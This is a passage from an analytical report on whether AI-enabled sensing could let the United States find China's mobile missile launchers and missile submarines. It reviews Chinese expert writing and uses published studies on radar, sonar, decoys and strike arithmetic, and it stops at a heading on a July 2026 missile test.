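Kaufman and Waidelich give the most useful comparison because they began with deterrence rather than AI. Many of the authors they reviewed believed that American technology was eroding China's second strike. The main findings list missile defence, rapid precision strike, and operations in space and cyberspace, but not AI, which could improve all of these. Authors writing about AI tend to find that it matters a great deal, while those writing about nuclear deterrence seem to have been more concerned with other things, at least until 2022.

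Su and Yuan reach the most reassuring conclusion, that Chinese experts are on the whole confident that strategic stability can last, partly because nuclear powers work hard to harden, hide and duplicate their forces. This is nearly the opposite of CSET's finding, although the two surveys cover overlapping years and similar kinds of author. Su and Yuan's selection includes several passages expressing great alarm, so it is probably safer to call the experts divided than confident.

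The largest survey, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (*International Affairs*, 2025), covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that were published from 1988 to 2022 and have both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The overwhelming majority urged China to act quickly on military AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few who urged caution, warning that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA.

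That survey is good evidence of a general fear of falling behind the United States, but poor evidence about nuclear weapons, because its search terms would have missed relevant articles by both sceptics and the alarmed. Jia and Wang's article and the 2019 *World Affairs* article about AI and nuclear war would both have been missed because their Chinese titles use "war" instead of "military". A follow-up by CSET, which draws on 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022, is about the obstacles to China's own military AI and does not settle the question either.

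These surveys show that the fear is a normal, respectable position among Chinese specialists, but not what share of China's nuclear planners hold it. They are not opinion polls, and people who write about military AI are more likely than other experts to think it important. An officer who thinks the subject overblown may never write about it. Authors also repeat each other, so two articles may not represent two independent opinions. For example, the phrase "unilaterally assured destruction" appeared in the *PLA Daily* in 2021 and again in Zhang Dongdong's *Global Review* article in 2022.

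### Which texts carry weight?

One way to rank Chinese texts is by how close their authors are to policy decisions. Leaders' speeches, white papers and government position papers come first, because they state policy. PLA books on doctrine come next. The best known, the *Science of Military Strategy*, is a National Defense University textbook that shows what the PLA teaches its senior officers. The *PLA Daily* follows. It is an official newspaper, but it also prints signed opinion pieces, including the 2021 article on AI. Below it are the journals of military universities and research institutes, and then the work of civilian scholars, who write most freely and usually know least about operational plans.

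This ranks sources by authority, but the more authoritative sources tend to be less candid. A government, for example, publishes a white paper for foreign readers. CSET read the work of officers and engineers partly because sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk" that commits no one. High-level plans are also a poor guide to the AI that a military builds.

Foreign analysts sometimes attribute the views of Chinese academics to Beijing. Yuan writes that "from Beijing's perspective" American AI could expose launch facilities on land and at sea and upset the nuclear balance. The Chinese source for this passage is an article by Ding and Jiang, who are university researchers, and a footnote just before it contains only a placeholder where more Chinese sources should be. The article is evidence of what informed civilians think, but it doesn't establish whether Beijing agrees.

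Senior Chinese officials mostly describe AI as an opportunity. The government's 2017 AI plan lists command and decision-making, war-gaming and military equipment among the technology's uses in national defence, according to Su and Yuan. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi directed the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. He predicted a "profound military revolution" and wanted China to use it to overtake its rivals. The 2019 defence white paper used the term "intelligentised warfare".

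Xi Jinping came closest to linking nuclear deterrence and AI in his report to the Communist Party's congress in October 2022. He called for a powerful "strategic deterrent force system" and faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces in a single list, which Yuan quotes, but the list does not give one as the reason for the other. China's 2015 defence white paper called for better early warning, command, missile penetration and rapid response in the nuclear forces before most Chinese strategists had begun to write about AI.

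The government's 2021 position paper on military AI is closer to the subject. According to Su and Yuan, it opposes the use of AI to undermine China's sovereignty and territorial security and calls for humans to control weapon systems, but does not explicitly mention nuclear ones. The November 2025 white paper made AI an official arms control subject by covering it, but that does not amount to saying that American software can find Chinese missiles.

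Neither Su and Yuan nor the Jamestown Foundation survey quotes an official Chinese statement that AI endangers the country's second strike. The Jamestown survey describes the government as emphatic about AI's potential and opaque about its nuclear build-up. The doctrinal books do not supply such a statement either. The National Defense University last revised the *Science of Military Strategy* in 2020, before most of the articles in this debate came out.

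Official silence is weak evidence that China's leaders are unworried, because a country that protects its missiles by hiding them has an obvious reason not to announce that its hiding places may be failing. The fear has been expressed at PLA universities and in the PLA's newspaper, but without official statements, outsiders can only infer whether the people who decide how many missiles to build share it.

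### Do the authors mean it?

Some of the fear seems to come from Western publications, which Cai, Ding and Jiang, and two PLA analysts all relied on. This reliance is common. Of the 140 articles covered in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, 90 mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. CSET also says that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they cite old or inaccurate projections.

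Chinese analysts' borrowing from American writing does little to show that their fear is insincere. American programmes to find missiles are secret, so these analysts have few better sources than what Americans publish about them. If American strategists write that they can hunt mobile launchers, a Chinese planner has reason to worry about the ambition as well as the capability. The underlying fear also existed in China before it involved AI. In 2002, Chinese researchers were writing about satellites that could track nuclear forces.

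CSET compares the Chinese discussion to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The gap did not exist, but the belief in it still affected American politics and spending. Chinese fears about AI could likewise affect policy even if they are mistaken.

A more cynical reading is that the theme is useful to Chinese diplomacy because it lets China blame the United States for the arms race and present its own new missiles as a response. Ding and Jiang blame Washington in this way. Chinese academics also know that foreigners read their journals, and they cannot publish freely on nuclear weapons.

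If the fear were mainly a diplomatic message, official statements would be the natural place for it, but it is hardest to find there. Much of the alarmed writing is in Chinese, in technical publications such as *Cruise Missiles* and the *Journal of Intelligence*, which would be an odd way to influence Washington. Chinese experts also disagree openly, which makes a coordinated campaign less likely. The sceptics could have a political motive too, since telling the United States that AI will never disarm China is a way to strengthen deterrence. Since both sides could have political motives, a scholar's conclusion is weak evidence of whether that scholar is sincere.

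A better reason for suspicion is that officers, engineers and institutes working on military AI gain funding from the belief that China is behind. CSET found that Chinese experts frequently use the gap with the United States to justify faster research and more investment. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* cites many people from this group. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University warned that a country that fell behind in intelligent warfare might never recover, because a war might not give it time. Articles about China's shortages of data and skilled people do not remove the suspicion, because shortages are also a reason to ask for money.

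The alarmed authors also recommend measures that need little funding, which is the best reply to the suggestion that they are writing to win budgets. Some want China to disguise its launchers or change their design, which is cheap. Others want limits on the technology itself. In proposals that Su and Yuan translate, Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun suggest agreements not to attack nuclear facilities with autonomous weapons, and Long Kun and Xu Nengwu want nuclear powers to ban AI from nuclear command systems altogether. A ban would rule out work that Chinese institutes might otherwise be paid to do. The wish for funding probably inflates the general claim that China is losing an AI race. It explains less of the narrower fear about the second strike, which several authors would rather address with camouflage or a treaty.

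## Can AI-enabled sensing find mobile missile launchers?

AI can already speed up the search for mobile missile launchers by picking likely vehicles out of large numbers of images. But to disarm China, the United States would have to find nearly all of its mobile launchers at about the same time, keep sight of them and hit them before they moved. Published studies suggest that this is still very difficult once the launchers have left their bases, and that satellites, weapons and Chinese deception matter at least as much as software.

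Launchers are much easier targets at their bases. China keeps them in garrisons in peacetime, and researchers can find the garrisons on commercial satellite images. The blogger pimpale therefore argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attack without warning would hardly need to track launchers. But a crisis would give China a reason to send the launchers out, and the attacker would then have to hunt for them.

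### From detection to confirmation

An attacker must complete five steps to destroy each launcher. AI is most useful for two of them, detection and identification, which consist largely of sorting data.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What else the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Searching images and signals for anything unusual | A sensor overhead, daylight, cloud, trees and hills |
| Identify | Telling a launcher from a lorry or a decoy | Sharp images and good examples to learn from |
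| Keep track | Matching sightings and predicting routes | How often satellites pass and whether they can see moving vehicles |
| Strike | Choosing a weapon and sending it the target | Flight time, range, accuracy and working communications |
| Confirm | Comparing images from before and after | Another look at the site before a surviving launcher fires |

The cameras and infrared sensors on American satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, but heavy cloud blocks both, and cameras need daylight. Radar works at night and through cloud. According to *AI and ISR*, a post on an online forum, software can search radar images, sounds and radio signals at the same time and match them in ways that used to take analysts weeks. But the software can't find a launcher that no sensor has recorded.

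Even accurate software can leave an attacker with mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 launchers are on the roads among 99,900 other large vehicles. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers would flag 95 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real. Firing one nuclear warhead at each of the 1,094 flagged vehicles would use about 60 per cent of the roughly 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed.

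A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would cut the false alarms to about ten. But it would also reject about five more real launchers, bringing the total missed to about ten of the hundred. It would not filter out decoys that fool both sensors.

Tracking is harder because a launcher can drive away between satellite passes. For example, a launcher moving at 60 km/h during a 24-minute gap could end up anywhere within 24 km of its last known position, an area of about 1,800 square km. A submarine-launched missile might take another 14 minutes to arrive, the flight time that Li Bin uses in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007). By then the radius would be 38 km and the area about 4,500 square km. AI can shorten the time it takes to analyze an image, but not the gap between passes or the missile's flight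 time.

The real area would usually be smaller, because a heavy vehicle has to follow roads and may have to go slowly. The Chinese speed limit for the poorest standard roads in uneven terrain is 20 km/h. At that speed, the launcher could get only 8 km away in 24 minutes, and the area would be about 200 square km.

The attacker also has to get the launcher's position to a weapon. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that sending the information and launching the strike both take time, and the launcher moves in the meantime. The United States would have to do this for launchers all over a large country at once. Horowitz thinks that assuming perfect tracking and immediate strikes places "a lot of faith in uncertain technologies".

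Conventional weapons make this harder still, because they destroy a much smaller area than nuclear ones, so the launcher's position must be known more exactly. Keeping drones overhead would also require control of the air, which the United States might not have in a war with China. In *Conventional Counterforce Strike*, Zhao (2011) judged that the United States was more likely to use conventional weapons against tactical nuclear forces than against intercontinental missiles.

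Confirming strike damage has become easier for fixed sites. The Middle East Forum's *The Glass Battlefield* describes how the Associated Press used commercial satellite images to show damage to Iranian missile bases within days of the first strikes in 2025. Mobile launchers are harder because an attacker would have very little time to determine whether the wreck on the road was a launcher or a decoy.

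### Can radar satellites follow a moving launcher?

China can move its launchers at night or under cloud, so an attacker that wants to follow them continuously needs radar. A radar satellite can pick out moving vehicles because a radio wave's frequency changes slightly when it bounces off something moving towards or away from the satellite. If the radar filters out echoes with an unchanged frequency, only the moving vehicles remain. Engineers call this a ground moving target indicator. It loses a launcher that stops, but the satellite can then switch to taking a still radar picture of the place where it stopped.

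Li's 2007 article is still the most detailed public study of whether this would work against China. Li assumed that the United States would deploy 21 such satellites at an altitude of 1,000 km between 2015 and 2020. Each could see an ordinary launcher up to 2,800 km away and watch one spot for about 13 minutes before the next satellite took over. Li also assumed that a Chinese DF-31 launcher would move occasionally in peacetime, at 20 km/h, in bad weather and without its warhead.

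The radar in Li's study easily loses track of the launcher. Ten-metre buildings beside the road would reduce its chance of detecting the vehicle to less than one in four, and trees on both sides would reduce it to almost zero. The radar also cannot detect a launcher driving at right angles to its line of sight, because the frequency of the reflected signal then hardly changes. On a straight road, that gap would last only 36 to 100 seconds. But if the launcher turned at a busy junction, the satellite might afterwards detect several vehicles, with no clear way to tell which one to follow.

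China could also put a flat-sided box over the launcher, which would reflect most of the radar waves away from the satellite. Li calculated how many satellites the United States would need to keep the same coverage. If the box cut the launcher's reflection to a fifth, the number would rise from 21 to 50. It would rise to 200 if the reflection fell to a fiftieth, and to 2,139 if it fell to about a thousandth, the theoretical limit. The box would work less well from the front, but Li still concluded that the system could not track launchers "from birth to death" if China took simple precautions.

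Some of this is out of date. Li thought 200 satellites would be too expensive, but private companies now operate networks of thousands. Most of those are communications satellites, though, and a radar that can follow vehicles from orbit may need a very large antenna. Li also wrote before modern AI. American planners at the time already expected software to predict a vehicle's path and, at a junction, to follow every road it might have taken. Better software could use past movements to rule out some of those roads.

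A more serious objection is that Li concentrated on one kind of sensor. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that mobile launchers and submarines were becoming much easier to find. They based this on the combined effect of many new sensors, including satellites, drones, unattended devices and cyber spying, according to a review by ISSF, a forum for security scholars. A launcher hidden from radar by trees could still be detected through its crew's radio signals or by a spy who sees it leave. The newer sensors can also watch continuously and send data in real time, whereas Cold War sensors mostly took occasional looks.

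The sensors would still have to work together. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on nuclear weapons in East Asia, asked in an interview with Inside Science whether anyone could combine all this information very reliably and get it to the right people in time. He also mentioned the quantity of data, which AI has since made much less of an obstacle. It is less clear that AI has made the combined information reliable enough for a country to start a nuclear war based on it.

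The United States was also slow to deploy satellites that could track moving vehicles. It began its first programme to develop them, Discoverer II, in 1998, and Congress ended it in 2000. In early 2024, Li and Wu wrote in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* that the United States had still not deployed such a system. Several organisations, including the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, had resumed the work, and Li and Wu thought a prototype radar might be in orbit about a year later. They expect a working system to threaten the survivability of China's mobile missiles.

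Recent American assessments differ mainly over how soon this could matter. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which introduces the collection containing Horowitz's article, warns that sensors, AI processing and precise conventional weapons may together put mobile nuclear forces at risk. Horowitz calls the effect "unclear". The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes a successful disarming strike as nearly impossible today, but predicts that this will change by the mid-2030s as AI makes military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build.

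Most Chinese authors worry about software that reads the images, while the foundation worries about AI that helps engineers build far more satellites and interceptors. Pimpale takes a similar view and estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build them in two to five years. AI is already doing much of the programming that Pimpale's scenario places in the 2030s. But the country would still have to manufacture, launch and test the satellites, and China could watch the launches.

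### How many launchers would survive?

Li also asked what would happen if the United States knew where every launcher was when it fired. The launchers would keep driving while the missiles were in the air, and the United States would need enough 100-kiloton warheads to cover every road they could have reached. For a road network of average density, Li's formula for the number of warheads per launcher is

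*n* = 0.17π*R*² / 2*r*

Here *R* is how far the launcher can drive in 14 minutes, 0.17 is the length of road in kilometres per square kilometre of China, and *r* is 2.875 km, the distance within which one warhead destroys a launcher. The formula gives two warheads per launcher at 20 km/h and eight at 40 km/h, or twice as many where the roads are very dense. Li expected China to have about 20 such launchers, so if the United States could have found them, a few hundred warheads would probably have destroyed them all despite their mobility.

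By Li's figures, the United States would need 264 to 528 warheads against China's current 132 launchers if they were moving at 20 km/h, and it could spare that many. At 40 km/h it would need 1,056 to 2,112, which might be more than it has deployed for all purposes, including deterring Russia. Li and Wu argue that the survival of China's weapons depends much more on American intelligence than on the size of either arsenal. That is true of launchers that stay hidden, but the size of the arsenals also seems to matter for launchers that the United States has found and that are moving quickly.

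In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how much of China's force would have survived a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" and interprets this to mean that China has a very low standard for effective deterrence. It is also possible that nobody had much reason to attack China in those years, in which case the absence of an attack is weak evidence that such a low standard would be enough in a serious crisis.

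*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the American research organisation the Center for Strategic and International Studies, applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and its likely forces in 2035. In the paper's analysis, China sends its launchers to underground sites in a crisis, and American sensors get several chances to detect them. Few mobile launchers survive an attack in peacetime. If China's forces are on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

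Chinese experts disagree about whether that counts as a second strike. Li and Wu assume that the United States would fire four interceptors at each incoming warhead, so 64 interceptors, their highest estimate, could engage 16 warheads. About a dozen of the surviving warheads would face no interceptor. That is slightly more than the ten missiles that one of the experts interviewed in 2014 wanted to get through, but a larger American missile defence could easily eliminate the margin.

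The result also depends on the chance of detecting each launcher, which CSIS took from Wu's study, and on the assumption that American surveillance will keep improving. The model estimates what would follow if AI made launchers easier to find, but it is not evidence that AI will do so. CSIS thinks an attack would remain very difficult. The United States would have to hold back about half of its deployed warheads for Russia, and the cruise missiles it might use instead could already be running short in a war with China.

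The same calculation used for China's twenty missiles in the 1990s shows how effective an attack on 100 moving launchers would have to be. It assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', and the figures are again invented.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |

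To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to detect, identify, track and strike it, so each step has to succeed more often than the attack as a whole. If each of the four steps worked 99 per cent of the time, the attacker would destroy about 96 of every 100 launchers, leaving four.

In practice, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent. The same software would look for all of them, one bank of cloud could cover a whole region, and one broken communications link could stop many strikes. In the 95 per cent case, if the launchers survive or are destroyed together in ten groups of ten because each group hides in its own way, the expected number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to 60 per cent. If the whole attack either works or fails, there is a 95 per cent chance that China loses every launcher and a 5 per cent chance that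 it loses none. Correlation makes both a perfect attack and a complete failure more likely, and no one could be sure beforehand how strong the correlation was.

### What happened in Iran

Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 is the closest recent example of a hunt for mobile launchers. According to CSIS, Israel says it destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the waves that followed. In 1991, American pilots had great difficulty hunting Iraq's Scud launchers. CSIS cites Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who argue that the Scud hunt is a poor guide to nuclear war because an attacker would prepare much more thoroughly for a nuclear opponent.

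Before its campaign against Iran, Israel spent years gathering intelligence, infiltrated the Iranian military and smuggled drones into the country. The campaign is better evidence of what old espionage methods can do alongside modern weapons than of what AI can do.

Israel's campaign against Iranian launchers is also weak evidence that the United States could disarm China. Destroying a third of the launchers was a success for Israel, but a nuclear attacker that left two-thirds of its target's launchers intact would face devastating retaliation. Israel could keep hunting after its first strikes, and it benefited whenever Iranian crews hid instead of firing. Delay would help the United States much less, because China's doctrine does not require quick retaliation and a crew that hid for a week would still have its missile.

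### Decoys, tunnels and deception

A launcher may survive even if it is seen, as long as the attacker cannot tell which of several vehicles is real. Li recommended decoys for this purpose, and the crews already had camouflage nets that distort a launcher's heat signal. In the earlier example, the detector mistook only 1 per cent of ordinary vehicles for launchers, but it might mistake nearly every decoy built to look like one. A hundred decoys could then cause nearly a hundred false alarms, and these would be the hardest to dismiss.

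Tunnels hide a launcher for most of its journey. Prathibha (2019) describes considerable Chinese spending on underground bunkers, where crews can also practise launches. Air Power Australia's *PLA Second Artillery Corps* maps a brigade of shorter-range missiles at Shangrao, with one garrison, three underground facilities and twelve launch sites. A launcher could drive from the garrison to a tunnel, wait there for orders and then go on to a launch site. However, satellites can watch the tunnel entrances, which do not move. CSIS adds that the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites with conventional weapons.

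The crew also has to come out to fire. Li cites an account of a Chinese exercise in which 27 minutes passed between the start of preparation and the launch. If that is typical, a launcher spotted immediately by satellite would be exposed for longer than the 14 minutes a submarine-launched missile needs to reach it. AI could make a real difference here, because the attacker would be watching known exits and launch areas, and saving a few minutes would matter. China could respond by building more exits or practising faster launches.

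Some Chinese authors have suggested misleading the software itself. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green explain that an opponent can design false data that makes image-recognition software give the wrong answer with high confidence. Training the software on such tricks helps somewhat, but in 2019 there was no complete solution. Even if the United States practised finding Chinese launchers for years in peacetime and did well every time, it would not know whether China was saving a different camouflage for war.

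Better sensors make deception harder. A painted wooden model may fool a camera, but to fool several kinds of sensor it would also have to reflect radar like a real launcher, give off the right heat, and travel with an escort. Attacking the sensors would also be difficult. Burdette (2025) argues that the survival of any one satellite matters less than whether the network can keep working after losing some. *The Future of Intelligence*, an article in the trade publication The Cipher Brief, predicts that a detection by one sensor will automatically trigger others. In that case, China would have to deceive or disable several at once.

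*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, describes mobile missiles and the methods of hunting them as evolving together, so that neither has a permanent advantage. Pimpale thinks a country with much better AI would adapt faster, but concedes in the same post that China could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. For now, the hiding side probably has the advantage, because it is enough for a tenth of its launchers to survive, while the attacker has to defeat every countermeasure at once with no chance to rehearse.

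### Why a weak capability can still frighten China

An American president would want to be confident of destroying almost every launcher before ordering an attack, while Chinese planners have to worry that an attack would work better than they expect. Suppose both governments think the chance of destroying each of 100 launchers is between 90 and 99 per cent. A cautious American planner would assume 90 per cent and expect ten launchers to survive, and a cautious Chinese planner would assume 99 per cent and expect only one to survive. Both assumptions are reasonable, so a capability that the American planner considered too weak to use would still alarm the Chinese planner.

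China has relied on first-strike uncertainty, an attacker's doubt that a first strike would succeed. Wu argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that this doubt must be large enough to deter. Better sensors can reduce it long before they eliminate it. Beijing would have trouble measuring how much remained, because the doubt exists in the minds of American officials and depends on secret programmes.

China cannot easily find out how well its launchers are hidden, either. When a satellite loses track of one, only the American operators know. Li wanted China to move its missiles occasionally in peacetime to show that they could escape. If they did, the Americans would learn something about the limits of their system, but China would learn nothing unless American officials told it, which they have little reason to do. Even if they did, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe them.

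Horowitz adds that people often overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later. Chinese fear of AI could therefore be strongest before the capability exists. In their 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues thought automation might improve attacks on nuclear forces or, "more likely yet, be seen to" do so.

Li saw this problem in 2007, when the United States was only planning such a system, and warned that an American claim to be able to track China's launchers could do harm even if it was false. Chinese leaders could leave the warheads safely in storage as long as they believed they could hide their missiles by moving them. If they believed the American claim, they might put the warheads on the missiles and drive them around the country, which would make an accident more likely.

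## Can AI-enabled sensing find Chinese missile submarines?

AI can help a navy pick out a submarine's faint sounds from the noise of the sea, but it has not made submarines easy to find. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so a satellite that can photograph a missile launcher on a road cannot see a submarine deep underwater. Even without AI, China's missile submarines are vulnerable because they are few and fairly noisy, and the United States learned to follow noisy submarines during the Cold War.

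### How a navy finds a submarine

Most methods of finding submarines depend on sound, which travels a long way in water. A nuclear submarine's machinery and propeller make noise, which passive sonar can pick up without revealing the searcher. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. According to *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025), navies can use passive sonar to detect a submarine and find its direction, and then active sonar to locate it. But a submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it often has time to leave.

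The table draws on *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), the most detailed recent public study of whether missile submarines can survive. The figures for listening arrays come from a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, between the Japanese islands of Miyako and Okinawa.

| Method | What it detects | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening array towed by a ship | Submarine noise | 1–6 km if the submarine is slow, 3–49 km if fast | Quiet submarines and noisy seas |
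| Listening array on the seabed | Submarine noise | 5–63 km if slow, 50–90 km if fast | Fixed position, and cables that an enemy can cut |
| Active sonar (one type, in the Yellow Sea) | Echoes | 3.5–5 km, sometimes more | Reveals the searcher |
| Magnetic detector | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km | Must pass almost overhead |
| Radar satellite | Traces of the wake at the surface | From orbit | Very weak signal from a slow, deep submarine |

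Detection ranges for a slow submarine vary more than tenfold because conditions in the sea vary. The Miyako Strait is about 250 km wide. Two seabed arrays would cover it if each could detect a submarine up to 63 km away in every direction, but it would take 25 arrays if the range were only 5 km.

An attack submarine can avoid the search by waiting near a port and following a missile submarine out. American crews followed Soviet submarines this way. Stefanick quotes David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the navy knew where every Soviet missile submarine was and had an attack submarine behind each one at sea. This worked because the American submarines were much quieter than the ones they followed. Passive sonar gives only a direction, so the follower must manoeuvre to estimate the distance, and it must be faster than its target while staying silent.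 Stefanick doubts that the United States will ever have such a large advantage over China.

### What machine learning adds

Sonar software has to classify sounds as submarines or ocean noise thousands or millions of times an hour. As in the search for launchers, fewer missed targets usually mean more false alarms. Machine learning can improve this trade-off by learning from recordings what a submarine sounds like. According to Stefanick, it works best when combined with older signal processing and knowledge of ocean physics, but even then it becomes less accurate as the signal weakens.

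Sanchez (2026) comes to a similar view in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real improvement in detection, and calls it "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

By a rough calculation that assumes sound spreads evenly in all directions, software that can pick out a signal a quarter as strong would double the detection range. That would be a considerable achievement. But in the waters east of Hainan Island, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can make a sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker, and software cannot recover sound that doesn't reach the microphone.

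AI can also combine reports from many sensors. Suppose five sensors each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a passing submarine. If the navy acts when any one of them reports a detection, its chance of detecting the submarine rises to 83 per cent. But if each sensor also has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to nearly 5 per cent. The software then has to identify which reports belong to the same submarine, and a few false alarms in a row can look like a real track. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that when false alarms become dense enough, tracking fails even with unlimited computing power.

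Submarines are also hard to identify. Finabel (2026), a research body for European armies, cites work showing that passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones. China has dozens of other submarines, so an American commander could follow the wrong one for weeks. China could also play a recording of a missile submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Generative AI might make the recording more convincing, though Stefanick thinks a simple looped recording would often be enough.

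### How long a search would take

Stefanick works through an example in which the United States hunts for five Chinese missile submarines in about 3 million square km of sea near China. Each has its own patrol area, which the Americans already know, and two American attack submarines search each area at 10 km/h. The attack submarines detect anything within 10 km and never have a false alarm, and China does nothing to stop them.

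Even so, searching every part of the area once takes 63 days. Since the missile submarines are moving, one of them can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found a given submarine after *t* days is then roughly

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/63)

The Americans would have about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five submarines after 60 days, and a 77 per cent chance after 180 days. If AI doubled the detection range, they would cover the area in half the time, and the 60-day chance would rise to about 45 per cent. AI could therefore matter a good deal in a long war. It would not make a sudden disarming attack possible, because the Americans would also have to keep tracking each submarine they found until they had found the rest.

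The ten attack submarines would be hard to spare. The United States had 50 in late 2022, about half of them in the Pacific, compared with 96 in the two oceans in 1985. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would want them for sinking Chinese ships and protecting aircraft carriers.

Underwater drones have trouble with energy and communications, although they look like a cheap substitute. Stefanick cites a Chinese study's calculation that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 560 km at 19 km/h, or 2,780 km at half that speed. It would run out of power in a little over a day at the faster speed and about 12 days at the slower one, while a nuclear submarine can stay out for months. Drones would therefore have to follow a submarine in relays, each signaling the next by sound. Stefanick calculates that if a signal carried 10 km, covering 10 million square km of open ocean would take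 about 100,000 drones.

On the same assumption, covering the waters near China would take about 30,000 drones. If the drones could signal each other over 30 km, the number would fall to about 3,300, which a rich country could probably build. But Stefanick thinks the submarine could hear even a signal sent over 10 km, and better AI would not make that signal quieter.

Chinese authors have a stronger case when they worry about drones waiting at narrow passages. These drones would not need to follow submarines very far, and a few dozen might be enough. The danger depends on whether China's submarines have to use the passages.

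### Home waters or the open Pacific

To reach the open Pacific, a Chinese submarine has to pass between islands that belong mostly to American allies and partners. It would usually leave the South China Sea through the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, and the East China Sea through the Miyako Strait. Chinese researchers know that the United States and Japan operate sensors in the exits from both seas.

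The alternative is to stay in a bastion, an area near the coast that a navy defends with aircraft, ships, mines and sensors. Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, the head of American naval intelligence, told a congressional commission in March 2026 that China counts protecting its missile submarines among the purposes of undersea warfare (*Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*, 2026). American submarines that search a bastion can be detected themselves. If Chinese sensors find American submarines at twice the rate that those submarines find Chinese ones, China has a two-thirds chance of making the first detection. A Chinese submarine that is being followed can also lead its pursuer past a Chinese sensor.

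It is unclear how much China needs this protection, because public estimates differ on how noisy its submarines are. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged the Jin class, which carries all of China's submarine-launched missiles, to be easier to detect than Russia's Akula class. Chinese sources have claimed that the Jin is about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, an older attack submarine, and that newer versions are quieter. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were "not so loud" that the navy could be sure of finding them once a crisis began. This was also an argument for a larger tracking effort, because Fanell wanted attack submarines to follow every one from port.

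Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, expects the next class, the Type 096, to be China's "first truly survivable" missile submarine, which implies that the current ones are not. Stefanick thinks the current ones could survive for months in a bastion, provided the United States had not followed them from port. Much of the disagreement arises because Erickson is describing how well the submarine itself hides, while Stefanick also counts the protection around it. China will have to depend on the bastion for some time. In *China's Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* (2026), the naval analyst Alex Luck told Naval News that there was no sign China had launched a Type 096, though two more submarines of the improved Jin class should enter service soon.

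Chinese submarines that stayed near home used to be unable to hit most American targets, because their older missile, the JL-2, can fly only about 7,200 km, too short to reach the continental United States from Chinese waters. The newer JL-3 can fly about 10,000 km. Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, writes that this range covers most of the continental United States from coastal waters, and Erickson describes a Pentagon map that shows the missile reaching Washington.

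The Bohai Sea, in China's far north, is about 8,600 km from Seattle, 9,900 km from Los Angeles and 11,200 km from Washington. Hainan is about 11,000 km from Seattle. A missile with a range of 10,000 km could therefore hit the western United States from the Bohai Sea, but nothing in the continental United States from the South China Sea. This fits the Federation of American Scientists' estimate that the submarines cannot reach the continental United States from where they operate. Some analysts suspect that the missile has a somewhat longer range, which would change this.

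The northern waters are shallow, which is a serious drawback. The Yellow Sea is nowhere deeper than 140 metres, and it gets shallower towards the Bohai. Shallow water makes submarines harder to hear, but it also keeps them near the surface, where aircraft radar can more easily detect their wakes. China would therefore have to keep American aircraft away. The South China Sea is much deeper and gives submarines more room, but their missiles would reach fewer targets from there. Longer-range missiles reduce this trade-off but do not eliminate it.

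### The July 2026 missile test

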